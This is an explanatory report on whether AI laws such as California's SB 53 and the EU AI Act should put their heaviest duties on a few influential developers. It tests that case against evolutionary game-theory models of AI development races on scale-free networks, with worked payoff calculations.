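# Whether AI regulation should concentrate obligations on the most influential developers

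## The question and the terms it uses

AI regulation is the law governing how organisations build, release and use artificial intelligence. Part of it applies to developers, the companies and research groups that train AI models, and especially to developers of general-purpose models, which can handle a wide range of tasks and power chatbots, coding tools and software agents. According to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, three US states (California, New York and Illinois) and the European Union have statutes on the most capable of these models. These laws put their heaviest duties on a small group of developers, identified by the computing power used to develop a model, by revenue, or by official designation. Lawmakers could instead impose the same duties on every developer.

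California has tried both approaches. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the state's AB 2013 applies broadly to developers who offer generative AI systems to Californians, whether or not they charge. Each must post a high-level description of the data used to develop its system, so a two-person startup with a free image generator must post the same kind of document as OpenAI. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has as its central duty publishing and following a "frontier AI framework", a written plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. This duty applies only to large frontier developers, defined as those that have used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model and whose corporate group took in more than $500 million in the previous year. A startup below the revenue threshold is exempt from this duty, however powerful its model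 is.

The choice is usually one of degree. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models basic duties, such as a copyright policy and a summary of training content, and gives providers of the most advanced models further duties of risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The dispute is over which developers should have the heavier duties. In this report, a covered developer is one to which a given law's main duties apply, and all other developers are uncovered.

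### Models, computing power and the firms that build on others' work

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts those numbers until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP measures a total, unlike the nearly identical abbreviation that chip makers use for operations per second. California's figure of 10^26 FLOP is a hundred million billion billion operations, ten times the EU's figure of 10^25. Under SB 53, the total also includes any later fine-tuning, which is further training that adjusts an existing model.

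Some developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, which lets them monitor how customers use the models and cut off those who abuse them. Others publish the weights and have no practical way to recall them once copies are in circulation. *Beyond the Binary*, a paper on the governance of such releases, defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download, modify and fine-tune. The training data and other components often stay private. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from across the range: EleutherAI's Pythia was fully open, Meta's Llama 3.3 was open-weight, and OpenAI offered GPT-4 only through its own interface.

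A rival can reproduce much of a model's ability without its weights through distillation, which means training a smaller or cheaper model on the stronger model's outputs. Maldonado lists distillation among several techniques that produce small models with much of a larger model's behaviour at a fraction of the cost.

Many firms that sell AI products do not train large models. A hospital software company, for example, might rent a general-purpose model and put it inside a note-taking tool. Such a firm is a downstream developer, meaning that it adapts or builds products on a model someone else made. EU law has a close equivalent, the "downstream provider". The European Commission's *Article 3*, the AI Act's list of definitions, describes this as a provider of an AI system that integrates an AI model.

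### Networks and evolutionary games

One argument for concentrating duties comes from a mathematical model of AI races. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated developers as points in a network. A link between two developers means that they compete and can observe and imitate each other. The number of links a developer has is its degree. In a well-mixed population, every developer is linked to every other, so all degrees are equal. In a scale-free network, most developers have few links and a handful, called hubs, have very many.

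The simulated developers play an evolutionary game. Each starts with a strategy, in this case always taking safety precautions or never taking them, and collects payoffs from its encounters with its neighbours. Then one developer, A, looks at a randomly chosen neighbour, B, and may copy B's strategy. The probability of copying is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(β(f_A − f_B)))

where f_A and f_B are the two developers' total payoffs and β sets how strongly success matters. With β = 1, the value in the simulations, A copies a neighbour who is 2 points ahead about 88% of the time, one who is level half the time, and one who is 2 points behind about 12% of the time. Nobody in the game plans ahead or weighs right and wrong. A strategy spreads because those who use it earn more than the neighbours who are watching them.

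Cimpeanu and colleagues report that holding a small minority of hubs to safe conduct can shift a much larger population. This finding makes the network model interesting to regulators.

### Four meanings of "influential"

A hub in that finding is a developer with many links, which is only one of at least four things people mean when they call a developer influential. The finding therefore doesn't necessarily mean that governments should regulate the big companies.

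In the race model, an influential developer is one with many competitive links. Cimpeanu and colleagues motivate this by observing that some companies compete in many markets and others in only a few. In everyday use, an influential developer is a large one, and SB 53's revenue test uses this sense. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) also use it in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They want the law to target large AI firms rather than particular models or uses, and suggest, as an illustration, a trigger of $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development. A developer can also be influential because its models are the most capable. The EU uses the term "high-impact capabilities" for models at least as capable as the strongest so far. Finally, a developer can be influential because others build on its work, so that a flaw in one model turns up in thousands of products.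 The AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers this too, since it refers to a model's "reach" and to effects that spread "across the value chain".

Bommasani and colleagues list four kinds of property that a law could use to single out developers: properties of the firm (such as head count), the cost of building the model, the model's performance on tests, and its impact once in use. These overlap closely with the four meanings, and cost often serves as a proxy for capability. Their examples do not include the number of rivals a developer has.

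Four hypothetical firms show how much the meanings of "influential" can differ. Aster sells chatbots, translation, image tools and legal search, and faces different competitors in each market. Boreal is a retailer that trained a large model to run its warehouses and answer its customers. Cinder is a small laboratory with a highly capable model and few clients. Dune releases its model weights for free.

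| Firm | Rival developers | Annual revenue | Best model | Outside products built on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aster | 40 | $300 million | a year behind the best | 60 |
| Boreal | 2 | $80 billion | a year behind the best | none |
| Cinder | 5 | $150 million | the most capable anywhere | 20 |
| Dune | 4 | $20 million | eight months behind the best | 9,000 |

A revenue threshold of $500 million covers only Boreal. A capability test covers Cinder. A count of dependent products covers Dune, if those products can be counted. Bommasani and colleagues caution that developers may not know how many products depend on their models, especially when the models are open. None of the three rules covers Aster, the only hub of the four.

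The reasons for regulating the four firms differ as well. Regulating Aster makes sense if its 40 rivals will copy what it does. Regulating Cinder makes sense if new dangers appear first in the most capable model, whether or not anyone copies Cinder's precautions. The hope with Dune is that a safer model will make 9,000 products safer, which depends on how downstream developers change the model after downloading it. The case for regulating Boreal is mostly that it can afford to comply.

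In practice, a leading laboratory may have the best model, high revenue, many rivals and many dependants at once, and then it hardly matters which meaning a lawmaker had in mind. But Bommasani and colleagues point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as proof that a small organisation can build a hugely influential model, which a test of company size could miss. They also note that such a test can wrongly include a giant from another industry that is only trying AI out, which roughly describes Boreal.

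### The argument in five premises

Stated in full, the case for concentrating duties on the most influential developers runs as follows.

1. A few developers determine most of the outcome, that is, how safely AI develops and how much harm it does.
2. A legal rule can identify those developers.
3. The duties change what those developers do.
4. The other developers either follow or matter little.
5. Extending the duties to everyone would cost more than it would gain.

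The sections below test these premises in turn. All five must hold, at least roughly, of the same firms. The argument fails if the first premise is true only of Aster, the second only of Boreal and the third only of Cinder.

Supporters of the first premise usually begin with how few firms work at the frontier, the leading edge of capability. The European Commission says "a handful of companies" develop models with systemic risk, though it allows that this may change. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American frontier firms at five to ten, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for governing AI through control of computing power, estimates that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. But these figures don't show that the few firms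 at the frontier determine the outcome. Only a handful of teams build Formula One cars, for example, and they don't determine how many people die on the roads. The premise also needs a mechanism, such as imitation of the leading firms or a concentration of the worst dangers in the most capable models.

The second premise concerns thresholds, which Bommasani and colleagues define as simple decision rules that apply more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a set value of some measurable quantity. The most common choice is training compute. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives three reasons: for a given type of model, compute correlates strongly with capability, it is relatively easy to measure, and its cost automatically exempts smaller developers. However, a threshold sets a single cutoff on a proxy for risk, while most risks vary continuously.

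A finding in California's SB 53 complicates the third premise. The Legislature found that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks, though not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. A duty to do what a firm already does may still stop it from backsliding, but the effect on conduct is harder to see than that of a duty to do something new.

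The fourth premise is that the others follow or matter little, and each half rests on different evidence. The first half is a claim about imitation, which the race model addresses. The second is a claim about where danger lies, and it could be true even if nobody imitated anybody. Leakage, the movement of risky activity from covered to uncovered actors, threatens both halves. For example, a customer refused by a covered developer's model may switch to an open-weight one. Even supporters treat the premise as provisional. The California Legislature found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous capabilities might spread widely, and they concede that they "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate the risks behind the frontier. They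 maintain that the leading firms would need special rules even then, which is a weaker claim than that such rules would be enough.

The fifth premise compares the burdens of a duty with its benefits, and the result depends heavily on the duty. SB 53's findings refer to avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that few officials have technical competence, so time a regulator spends on a harmless startup leaves less time for overseeing the firms that worry people most. Their cautionary example is HB 1709, a Texas bill under consideration until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk plans and impact assessments for any system with a material effect on a consumer's access to services or jobs. On their reading, an employer might have needed an assessment merely to advertise a job on social media,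 because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The bill covered far more than developers, though, so it is better evidence about regulating every use of AI than about regulating every developer.

AB 2013 is the closer comparison, and it requires much less. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted their disclosures, according to the Institute for Law & AI. xAI, a large developer, challenged the law in court. It argued that the disclosures would expose trade secrets, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page on the case by the advocacy group CAIDP. In March 2026 a judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). A two-person company can probably manage a web page about its training data. Revising a catastrophic-risk plan every year, with outside evaluators and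 quarterly reports to the state, would be harder.

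## The race model in which a few well-connected developers sway the rest

In the race model, safe or unsafe conduct spreads by imitation. Developers copy rivals that earn more, so a developer with many rivals has many potential imitators. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) analysed the game for a well-mixed population. Cimpeanu and colleagues then studied the same game on networks, where some developers can have many more rivals than others.

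### The rules of the race

Two developers race towards a decisive lead in an AI market. In each round, a developer plays either SAFE, which means taking precautions at a cost c, or UNSAFE, which means skipping them, avoiding that cost and working s times as fast. A developer that always plays SAFE needs W rounds to finish, and one that always plays UNSAFE needs W/s. The first to finish wins a prize B, which the two split if they finish together. Each round, they also share a market worth b in proportion to their speeds.

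A developer that skips precautions faces two risks. In each round, its conduct comes to light with probability p_fo, in which case customers shun its product and it earns nothing from the market that round. A disaster could also wipe out everything it has earned. The probability of such a disaster is p_r for a developer that never takes precautions, and half that for one that skips them half the time.

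Cimpeanu and colleagues used these values on their scale-free networks:

| Symbol | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| W | rounds needed to win | 100 (early race) or 1,000,000 (late race) |
| B | prize for winning | 10,000 |
| b | market income per round, shared by the two rivals | 4 |
| c | cost of precautions per round | 1 |
| s | speed of an unsafe developer (a safe one has speed 1) | 1 to 5 |
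| p_fo | chance per round that unsafe conduct comes to light | 0 to 1 |
| p_r | chance of disaster for a developer that is always unsafe | 0 to 1 |
| β | how strongly success matters in imitation | 1 |

Each developer's market income from a round depends on both developers' moves. Each cell below gives the income of the developer named on the left.

| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
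| SAFE | −c + b/2 | −c + (1 − p_fo)·b/(s + 1) + p_fo·b |
| UNSAFE | (1 − p_fo)·sb/(s + 1) | (1 − p_fo²)·b/2 |

Two safe developers each pay for precautions and take half the market. If a safe developer has an unsafe rival whose conduct stays hidden, the safe developer gets the slower developer's share, b/(s + 1), and the rival gets the faster developer's share. If the rival's conduct is discovered, the safe developer gets the whole market.

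The bottom-right cell gives the payoff to an unsafe developer whose rival is also unsafe. The developer earns something only if its own conduct goes undetected, which has probability 1 − p_fo. It then gets half the market if its rival also goes undetected, and all of it otherwise. Its payoff is therefore (1 − p_fo) × [(1 − p_fo)·b/2 + p_fo·b], which simplifies to (1 − p_fo²)·b/2. Cimpeanu and colleagues derive this expression in their text, as do Han and colleagues, but the payoff table in the network paper mistakenly has (1 − p_fo)·b/2. The calculations here use the derived expression. The mistaken term would make little difference in the early-race example below (38 instead of 38.25), but in the late-race example it would cut the payoff of two unsafe developers from 1.16 to 0.73 and reverse the conclusion.

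A second table adds the prize and the risk of disaster. It covers developers that are always safe or always unsafe, the only two strategies in the network version. Payoffs are averages per round, and π stands for the matching cell of the first table. S means safe, U means unsafe, and the developer's own move comes first.

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | B/(2W) + π_SS | π_SU |
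| Always unsafe | (1 − p_r)·(sB/W + π_US) | (1 − p_r)·(sB/(2W) + π_UU) |

A safe developer never wins against an unsafe one, so in that pairing it earns only market income. The unsafe winner collects B after W/s rounds, or sB/W per round. An unsafe developer loses everything in a disaster, so the factor (1 − p_r) applies to its whole payoff.

### An early race, worked through

In an early race the prize is near and dwarfs interim profits, or in symbols B/W is much larger than b. With a prize of 10,000 and 100 rounds to go, the prize is worth 100 per round, against a market worth 4. Let unsafe developers be 1.5 times as fast, with a 50% chance of exposure in each round and a 50% chance of disaster. The second table then becomes:

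| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 50 + 1 = 51 | 1.8 |
| Always unsafe | 0.5 × (150 + 1.2) = 75.6 | 0.5 × (75 + 1.5) = 38.25 |

A developer earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. It earns 75.6 instead of 51 against a safe rival, and 38.25 instead of 1.8 against an unsafe one. But when both are unsafe, each earns 38.25, less than the 51 each would earn if both were safe. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In a well-mixed population, unsafe developers always earn more than safe ones, so others imitate them until no safe developers remain.

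The problem arises only in a middle range of risk. Since the prize swamps market income in an early race, the π terms can drop out. A population of safe developers then earns more than a population of unsafe ones when

B/(2W) > (1 − p_r)·sB/(2W), that is, when p_r > 1 − 1/s.

That is the lower end of the range. The upper end is the point at which unsafe conduct stops spreading. Suppose half the population is safe and half unsafe, so that everyone meets both kinds equally often. Safe developers earn more on average if the top row of the table adds up to more than the bottom row:

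B/(2W) > (1 − p_r)·(sB/W + sB/(2W)) = (1 − p_r)·3sB/(2W), that is, when p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

Han and colleagues derive this bound using risk dominance. Safe conduct is risk-dominant if a lone safe developer is more likely to take over an unsafe population than a lone unsafe developer is to take over a safe one. In a large population, this condition reduces to the sum above.

With s = 1.5, what Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone runs from a disaster probability of 0.33 to 0.78. In this range, developers would earn more if all were safe, but imitation makes them unsafe. Below it is the "innovation zone", where haste earns more and developers choose it. Above it is the "compliance zone", where disaster is so likely that safe conduct spreads without help. More rivals in the same race widen the dilemma zone, because one reckless developer can take the prize from all the careful ones. With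 five developers in the race, the zone runs from 0.33 to 0.94.

These boundaries depend on whose losses count, and the model includes only developers. "Better" here means only that they earn more on average. At a 30% risk of disaster, for instance, developers earn an average of 53.55 each if all are unsafe and 51 if all are safe, so that risk falls in the innovation zone. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a disaster takes some or all of the safe rival's income, and the early-race boundaries stayed where they were. Neither version counts harm to the public, and a regulator who counted it would want precautions at far lower levels of risk.

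The numbers also depend on averaging payoffs over rounds, which rewards an unsafe developer for finishing sooner as well as for finishing first. If payoffs are totalled over the whole race instead, an unsafe developer with a safe rival expects 5,040 in the example, slightly less than the 5,100 it would get by being safe too. At a 50% risk, developers would then have no incentive to cut corners against a safe rival, though none would want to be the only safe developer in an unsafe field. Averaging makes sense if a developer that finishes early can move straight on to another race.

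Exposing unsafe conduct makes little difference in an early race. Even if it were exposed in every round, an unsafe developer would average 75 against a safe rival, because it would lose market income but not the prize. Han and colleagues found the same early-race result when the loss of income continued into later rounds. Detection would deter unsafe conduct in this game only if the penalty affected the prize, for example by keeping the finished system off the market.

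The model's winner-takes-all prize is a strong assumption. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that models of AI development and regulation largely focus on such scenarios, but that laboratories may also cooperate, for instance by testing each other's systems or sharing extraordinary profits.

### In a late race, caution can be the problem

In a late race, the prize is so distant that interim profits dominate. With a million rounds to go, the prize of 10,000 is worth only 0.01 per round. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on the market, where exposure does matter.

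Consider a 60% chance of exposure per round and a 10% chance of disaster, one of the settings that Cimpeanu and colleagues use. The payoffs are then roughly:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1.01 | 2.04 |
| Always unsafe | 0.88 | 1.16 |

The incentives here are the reverse of those in the early race. A developer earns more by acting safely whatever its rival does, largely because it gains the whole market whenever an unsafe rival fails. But two unsafe developers earn 1.16 each and two safe ones only 1.01, so imitation makes developers more cautious than is best for their profits. Han and colleagues conclude that risk-taking may need encouragement in this case.

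The boundary in a late race is p_r = 1 − (b − 2c)/(b(1 − p_fo²)), where p_r is the risk of disaster and p_fo is the chance of exposure. If the chance of exposure is 60%, the boundary is about 0.22, and developers do better if all are safe when the risk of disaster is higher than that. (The network paper prints this condition with its inequality sign reversed; Han and colleagues give it correctly.) The same rule can therefore raise developers' payoffs in one race and lower them in another. To tell which, a regulator would need to know both the risk of disaster and how far away the prize is.

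### Why a hub can lead its neighbours to safety

In a well-mixed early race, safe developers lose at every level of risk in the dilemma zone. Networks change this because some developers have more rivals than others. Each developer plays the game against all its neighbours at once with a single strategy, and its payoffs from these games are added together.

The sums in this part are the report's own arithmetic, using the early-race payoffs above. Take a hub with 20 links:

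| | All 20 neighbours safe | All 20 neighbours unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe hub | 1,020 | 36 |
| Unsafe hub | 1,512 | 765 |

An unsafe hub earns the most, 1,512, when all its neighbours are safe. But the neighbours see its income and copy it, and once they are all unsafe the hub earns only 765. A safe hub earns more with each neighbour that copies it, up to 1,020. A small unsafe developer with four links earns at most 302.4, even if all four neighbours are safe. A safe hub earns more than that once six of its 20 neighbours are safe.

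With gaps this large, a developer in an early race almost always copies a richer neighbour when it looks at one. Under the imitation rule with β = 1, even a lead of 10 points makes the probability of copying 99.995%. Neighbours also look at a hub far more often than it looks at them. If each of the hub's 20 neighbours has four links, about five of them look at the hub per generation (the time in which each player gets, on average, one chance to imitate), while the hub looks at about one of them.

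Suppose that two hubs with 20 links each are rivals, and that all their other neighbours have already copied them. The safe hub earns about 971 and the unsafe one about 802, so the unsafe hub will switch once it compares incomes, and its followers will tend to switch too. If the hubs had compared incomes at the start, when half of each one's neighbours were safe, the unsafe hub would have earned about 1,139 and the safe one 528, and the safe hub would have switched instead. An unsafe hub with 25 or more links also earns more than a safe hub with 20, even after the unsafe hub's followers have copied it.

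This mechanism appears in earlier research on cooperation. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, simulated 10,000 players in three standard games in which each player can cooperate with the others or exploit them. In all three games, cooperation did better when the numbers of links were more unequal. They also compared two networks in which players had the same numbers of links but different partners, and cooperation did better in the one where the best-connected players were linked to one another. The loss a cooperator suffers when exploited held cooperation back more than the temptation to exploit did. That loss is severe in the early AI race, where a safe developer with an unsafe rival earns 1.8 but would earn 38.25 if it were unsafe too.

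Later work on scale-free networks suggests that hubs can spread both cooperation and exploitation. *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014) attributes the success of cooperation mainly to the very high payoffs of hubs with many cooperating neighbours. *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation* (2021) adds that when a hub turns to exploitation, other hubs are likely to follow.

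A hub that rarely reconsiders its strategy would be safer from this. Meng, Cornelius and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates*, examined two linked hubs, each with its own ring of small neighbours. Cooperation usually spread to one hub first, then to that hub's neighbours, then to the other hub and finally to everyone else. It was most vulnerable before the first hub's neighbours had all begun cooperating, when the hub could still copy an exploiter. Making hubs reconsider less often gave cooperation time to become established among their neighbours. Their model averages each player's payoffs and lets success influence copying only slightly, so its numerical results do not apply to the race model. But Cimpeanu and colleagues tested the extreme case of the same idea, a developer that never reconsiders.

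### What happened on the networks without intervention

Cimpeanu and colleagues first let the race run by itself on two kinds of scale-free network. Each had 1,000 players with four links on average, and grew one player at a time. In a Barabási–Albert network, a newcomer links to two existing players and is more likely to choose those that already have many links. In a Dorogovtsev–Mendes–Samukhin network, the newcomer picks an existing link at random and links to the players at both ends. This creates many triangles, so a developer's rivals are often each other's rivals too, a property called clustering.

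Each average covers 250 runs, 25 on each of ten networks of the same kind. Players started with randomly chosen strategies, and each run lasted 10,000 generations, or ten million chances to imitate.

In the early race, unequal numbers of links made unsafe conduct less common across almost the whole range of speeds and risks. On a square grid, where every developer has exactly four neighbours, the outcome had stayed close to that of a well-mixed population, so a network alone was not enough. Clustering strengthened the effect, clearly so at disaster risks of 0.5 and 0.65.

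Within the dilemma zone, the network helped most at high risk, where hubs turned safe before most of the population, and failed to help at low risk. Payoffs may explain the difference. At a risk of 0.65, a safe hub with safe followers earns almost twice as much as an unsafe hub with unsafe followers. At 0.35 it earns less than 3% more, so a slightly larger unsafe hub can easily earn more than it does. Summarizing their work in *Network Diversity Promotes Safety Adoption in Swift Artificial Intelligence Development*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues describe the region that needs regulation as "diminished, but not completely eliminated".

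In the late race, by contrast, hubs favoured unsafe development, which raised developers' payoffs where the risk of disaster was low. In the late-race example above, a safe hub's income falls from about 41 to 20 once 20 unsafe neighbours copy it, whereas an unsafe hub with unsafe followers keeps about 23. But unsafe conduct also rose somewhat beyond the boundary at which safety becomes better for the developers, which Cimpeanu and colleagues list as a rare drawback.

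All these gains depend on summing each player's payoffs across its links, since they largely disappeared when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided that sum by the player's number of links.

### Fixing the hubs to safe conduct

To imitate regulation of key developers, Cimpeanu and colleagues introduced "zealots", simulated developers that always take precautions whatever they earn. They assigned this role first to the player with the most links and worked downwards. They classified a player as a hub if it had at least a third as many links as the best-connected player in the network.

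In this idealised form of regulation, the chosen developers always comply, and nobody has to inspect or fine them. The policy's cost is whatever income those developers lose by being safe. The simulation leaves this out because their behaviour is fixed regardless of what they earn.

| Race and setting | Better for developers as a group | Effect of fixing the best-connected players |
|---|---|---|
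| Early, 50% risk of disaster | all safe | safety rises sharply as hubs are added, then levels off |
| Early, 10% risk | all unsafe | unsafe conduct declines gradually |
| Late, 30% risk | all safe | one fixed player in the largest hub usually converts everyone |
| Late, 10% risk | all unsafe | one fixed player usually converts everyone here too |

In the early race at 50% risk, most of the gain came from the hubs. Adding the best-connected players of the middle group brought a smaller gain, and fixing more players after that made little difference. The steep initial rise did not appear when Cimpeanu and colleagues started with the less connected members of the best-connected tenth of the population. This is the paper's best evidence for choosing developers by their links, since it compares hubs with players only a little less connected.

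At 10% risk in an early race, developers earn less under the same policy than they would if all were unsafe. The loss is modest because most of the other players behave as before. Cimpeanu and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a regulator who doesn't know the true risk could fix the behaviour of a few hubs and gain a lot if the risk is high, but lose little if it is low. This applies only to early races.

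In a late race, fixing one player (0.1% of the population) as safe was enough to make everyone safe in most runs, provided that player was in the largest hub. This result is easy to misuse because it held equally where universal safety made the developers worse off, so a well-meant rule for one firm could stop innovation that the model counts as beneficial. It also comes from the kind of race in which safe conduct already has the higher payoff in every pairing, so the hub only has to move the population in a direction that payoffs favour.

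A small minority of developers did not solve the problem in the early race, the one that worries people who fear a dash for powerful AI. In supplementary tests on the clustered networks, Cimpeanu and colleagues fixed 10% of the hubs, chosen at random, and gave them extra help. In one version, the fixed players received a bonus worth 200 points per round, as if they too could develop at high speed. In the other, they received ten million points, enough that any neighbour that looked at them would copy them. Both brought only very slight improvements. The ten million points worked better when the risk of disaster was low, and the speed bonus worked better when it was high, but Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that such a small group is "not sufficient to mitigate the race tensions entirely".

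The usual formula for networks of this type gives only around ten hubs among 1,000 players under the paper's definition, so a tenth of the hubs may be a single developer. The test therefore shows the limits of regulating one or two hubs, and is weaker evidence about regulating all ten.

A rough calculation, again the report's own, shows why the two races differ so much. A hub that always stays safe is linked to 20 unsafe neighbours, each with three other links, all to unsafe rivals. In the late race at 10% risk, the hub earns about 41 and each neighbour about 4, so any neighbour that compares itself with the hub copies it. In the early race at 50% risk, the hub earns 36 and each neighbour about 190, so no neighbour has reason to copy it. The hub becomes worth copying only when enough of its neighbours are already safe, which depends on how the race began and on what other hubs are doing.

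Heavily subsidising the hub also helps little, because a neighbour that copies it gets none of the subsidy. The neighbour becomes a safe developer with three unsafe rivals and earns about 56. The next time it compares itself with one of those rivals, it sees a much higher income and switches back. Developers with no link to the hub never see its success. In the model, a regulator would therefore do better to cover several hubs that compete with one another, or to pay the followers as well as the hub.

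The claim that regulating the hubs is enough goes further than these findings. Cimpeanu and colleagues sometimes come close to making it, as when they write that race tensions "can be mitigated in nearly all cases" by enforcing safety on a very select minority. But mitigating tensions only means reducing them, and in their results for the early race, the reduction depends on the level of risk, clustering and how many hubs are fixed. They also recommend that governance continue when the race is early or its timing is unknown.

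### Developers that respond to their rivals

Every player in the network version is either always safe or always unsafe until it copies another player. Cimpeanu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest adding conditional strategies, in which a developer's move depends on what its rival has done. Han and colleagues had included one, which starts safe and then repeats the rival's previous move. In the well-mixed early race, it left the boundaries of the dilemma zone unchanged because the unsafe developer still won the prize through its head start. In the late race, it could limit unsafe conduct, especially where exposure was unlikely. Neither paper tested it on a scale-free network.

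People seem to respond to their rivals in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a version of the race in pairs. Each round they chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate reward. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and the player who had gone further won 100 points. A winner who had played Unsafe risked losing everything, with a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

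In the planned comparisons, players facing a 90% maximum risk were no more careful than those facing 60%, and a separate test of people's appetite for risk did not predict how they played. In an unplanned analysis, the rival's last move did predict unsafe play. When the race was level, players who had just played Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if their rival had just played Unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead.

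This could strengthen or weaken the case for targeting hubs. Rivals that respond to caution with caution might follow a safe hub even when it earns too little to attract imitators, which would make targeting hubs more effective than it is in the simulations. But a developer in a network has several rivals, and an unsafe one could provoke it even as a safe hub reassures it. A developer that fears falling behind may also respond to whichever rival is moving fastest. The experiment had only two players per race and no hubs, so it doesn't show which of these effects would be stronger.

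The players' behaviour casts doubt on how reliably people follow success. To match it, Fernández Domingos and Han needed an imitation rule with β = 0.01 and frequent random changes of strategy. This value is not directly comparable with the β = 1 of the network simulations, because the two games use different payoffs. Still, at β = 0.01 a player who sees a rival 100 points ahead copies that rival only about 73% of the time, whereas a lead of that size makes copying almost certain in the early-race simulations.

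## Whether real AI developers fit the network model

Cimpeanu and colleagues generated their networks using mathematical rules, not data on AI companies, and they acknowledge that the real pattern of links among developers is unknown. How well their result applies to real developers depends on which features of the simulated networks produce it and whether real developers' networks share those features.

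### Income that adds up over rivals

Because each link in the simulations is a separate race and the payoffs are added up, a developer with 20 links can win as many as 20 prizes. If each total is divided by the number of links, the early-race payoffs look very different:

| Developer | Links | Total income | Income per link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe hub, all neighbours safe | 20 | 1,020 | 51 |
| Unsafe hub, all neighbours unsafe | 20 | 765 | 38.25 |
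| Small unsafe developer, all neighbours safe | 4 | 302.4 | 75.6 |
| Small unsafe developer, half its neighbours safe | 4 | 227.7 | 56.9 |

If developers compare total income, the small unsafe developer copies the safe hub, but if they compare income per link, the hub copies the small developer, even one with only two safe rivals to take advantage of. The safe hub still does better than an unsafe hub of the same size, but having more links no longer keeps it from copying smaller unsafe developers.

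When payoffs were divided in this way, scale-free networks kept little of their advantage. Cimpeanu and colleagues found only slightly more safety than in a well-mixed population in the early race's dilemma zone, and more unwanted unsafe conduct in one part of the late race. These results cover only races without intervention. The researchers' tests of fixed safe players on networks used summed payoffs, so those tests don't show whether regulated hubs would lead others to act safely when payoffs are divided.

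Earlier research on cooperation suggests that the advantage fades gradually. In *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007) gave a player with total income P and k links the score αP + (1 − α)P/k, which is the sum when α = 1 and the average when α = 0. Cooperation declined steadily as they lowered α, until it did about as well as on a network of equals. Yet at every value above zero that they tried, strategies still spread mainly from well-connected players to poorly connected ones. The race payoffs follow a similar pattern, since the safe hub in the table outscores the small unsafe developers whenever α is above about 0.03. But a hub that others copy can still fail to spread cooperation. Szolnoki and colleagues attribute this failure at low values of α to hubs changing strategy much more often.

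Maintaining links can also reduce a developer's payoff. *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, by Masuda, charged players a fee for each link in a game where two cooperators earned 1 each. Once the fee reached 0.24, hubs began to follow their less connected neighbours instead of leading them, and at a fee of 1 the benefit of the scale-free network had gone. The fee made no difference where everyone had the same number of links. In the early AI race, the fee would have to be fairly large to erase a safe hub's lead. At the start, when half of everyone's neighbours are safe, a safe hub with 20 links earns 528 and a small unsafe developer earns 227.7. Erasing that lead would take a fee of about 19 per link. For comparison, two safe rivals each earn 51 from their race.

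Real companies probably fall between the sum and the average. Entering another market takes staff, computing capacity and legal work, but a company that succeeds in several markets earns more than one that succeeds in a single market. Summing suits Aster, the hypothetical firm with different competitors in translation, image tools and legal search. It suits a leading laboratory much less well if all its rivals are racing to build the same general-purpose system. Such a laboratory can win that race only once, however many rivals it beats, but summing would count the win once per rival. Imitators may also take a company's size into account, since a startup that sees a giant's profits has little reason to attribute them to the giant's safety precautions.

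The advantage of summing payoffs also depends on the number of links. *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* reports that as the average number of links rises, cooperation under summed payoffs falls and the gap between summed and averaged payoffs narrows. The simulated developers had only four links on average, but most frontier AI developers may well be linked to most of the others.

### A few laboratories that nearly all compete

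Ball and Ramakrishnan place five to ten American firms at the frontier. These firms largely sell the same things, such as chatbots, coding tools and access to general-purpose models, and compete for many of the same customers. If each firm is a rival of nearly all the others, they all have almost the same number of links in the network and none is a hub. That structure is much closer to a small well-mixed population than to a scale-free network of 1,000 nodes.

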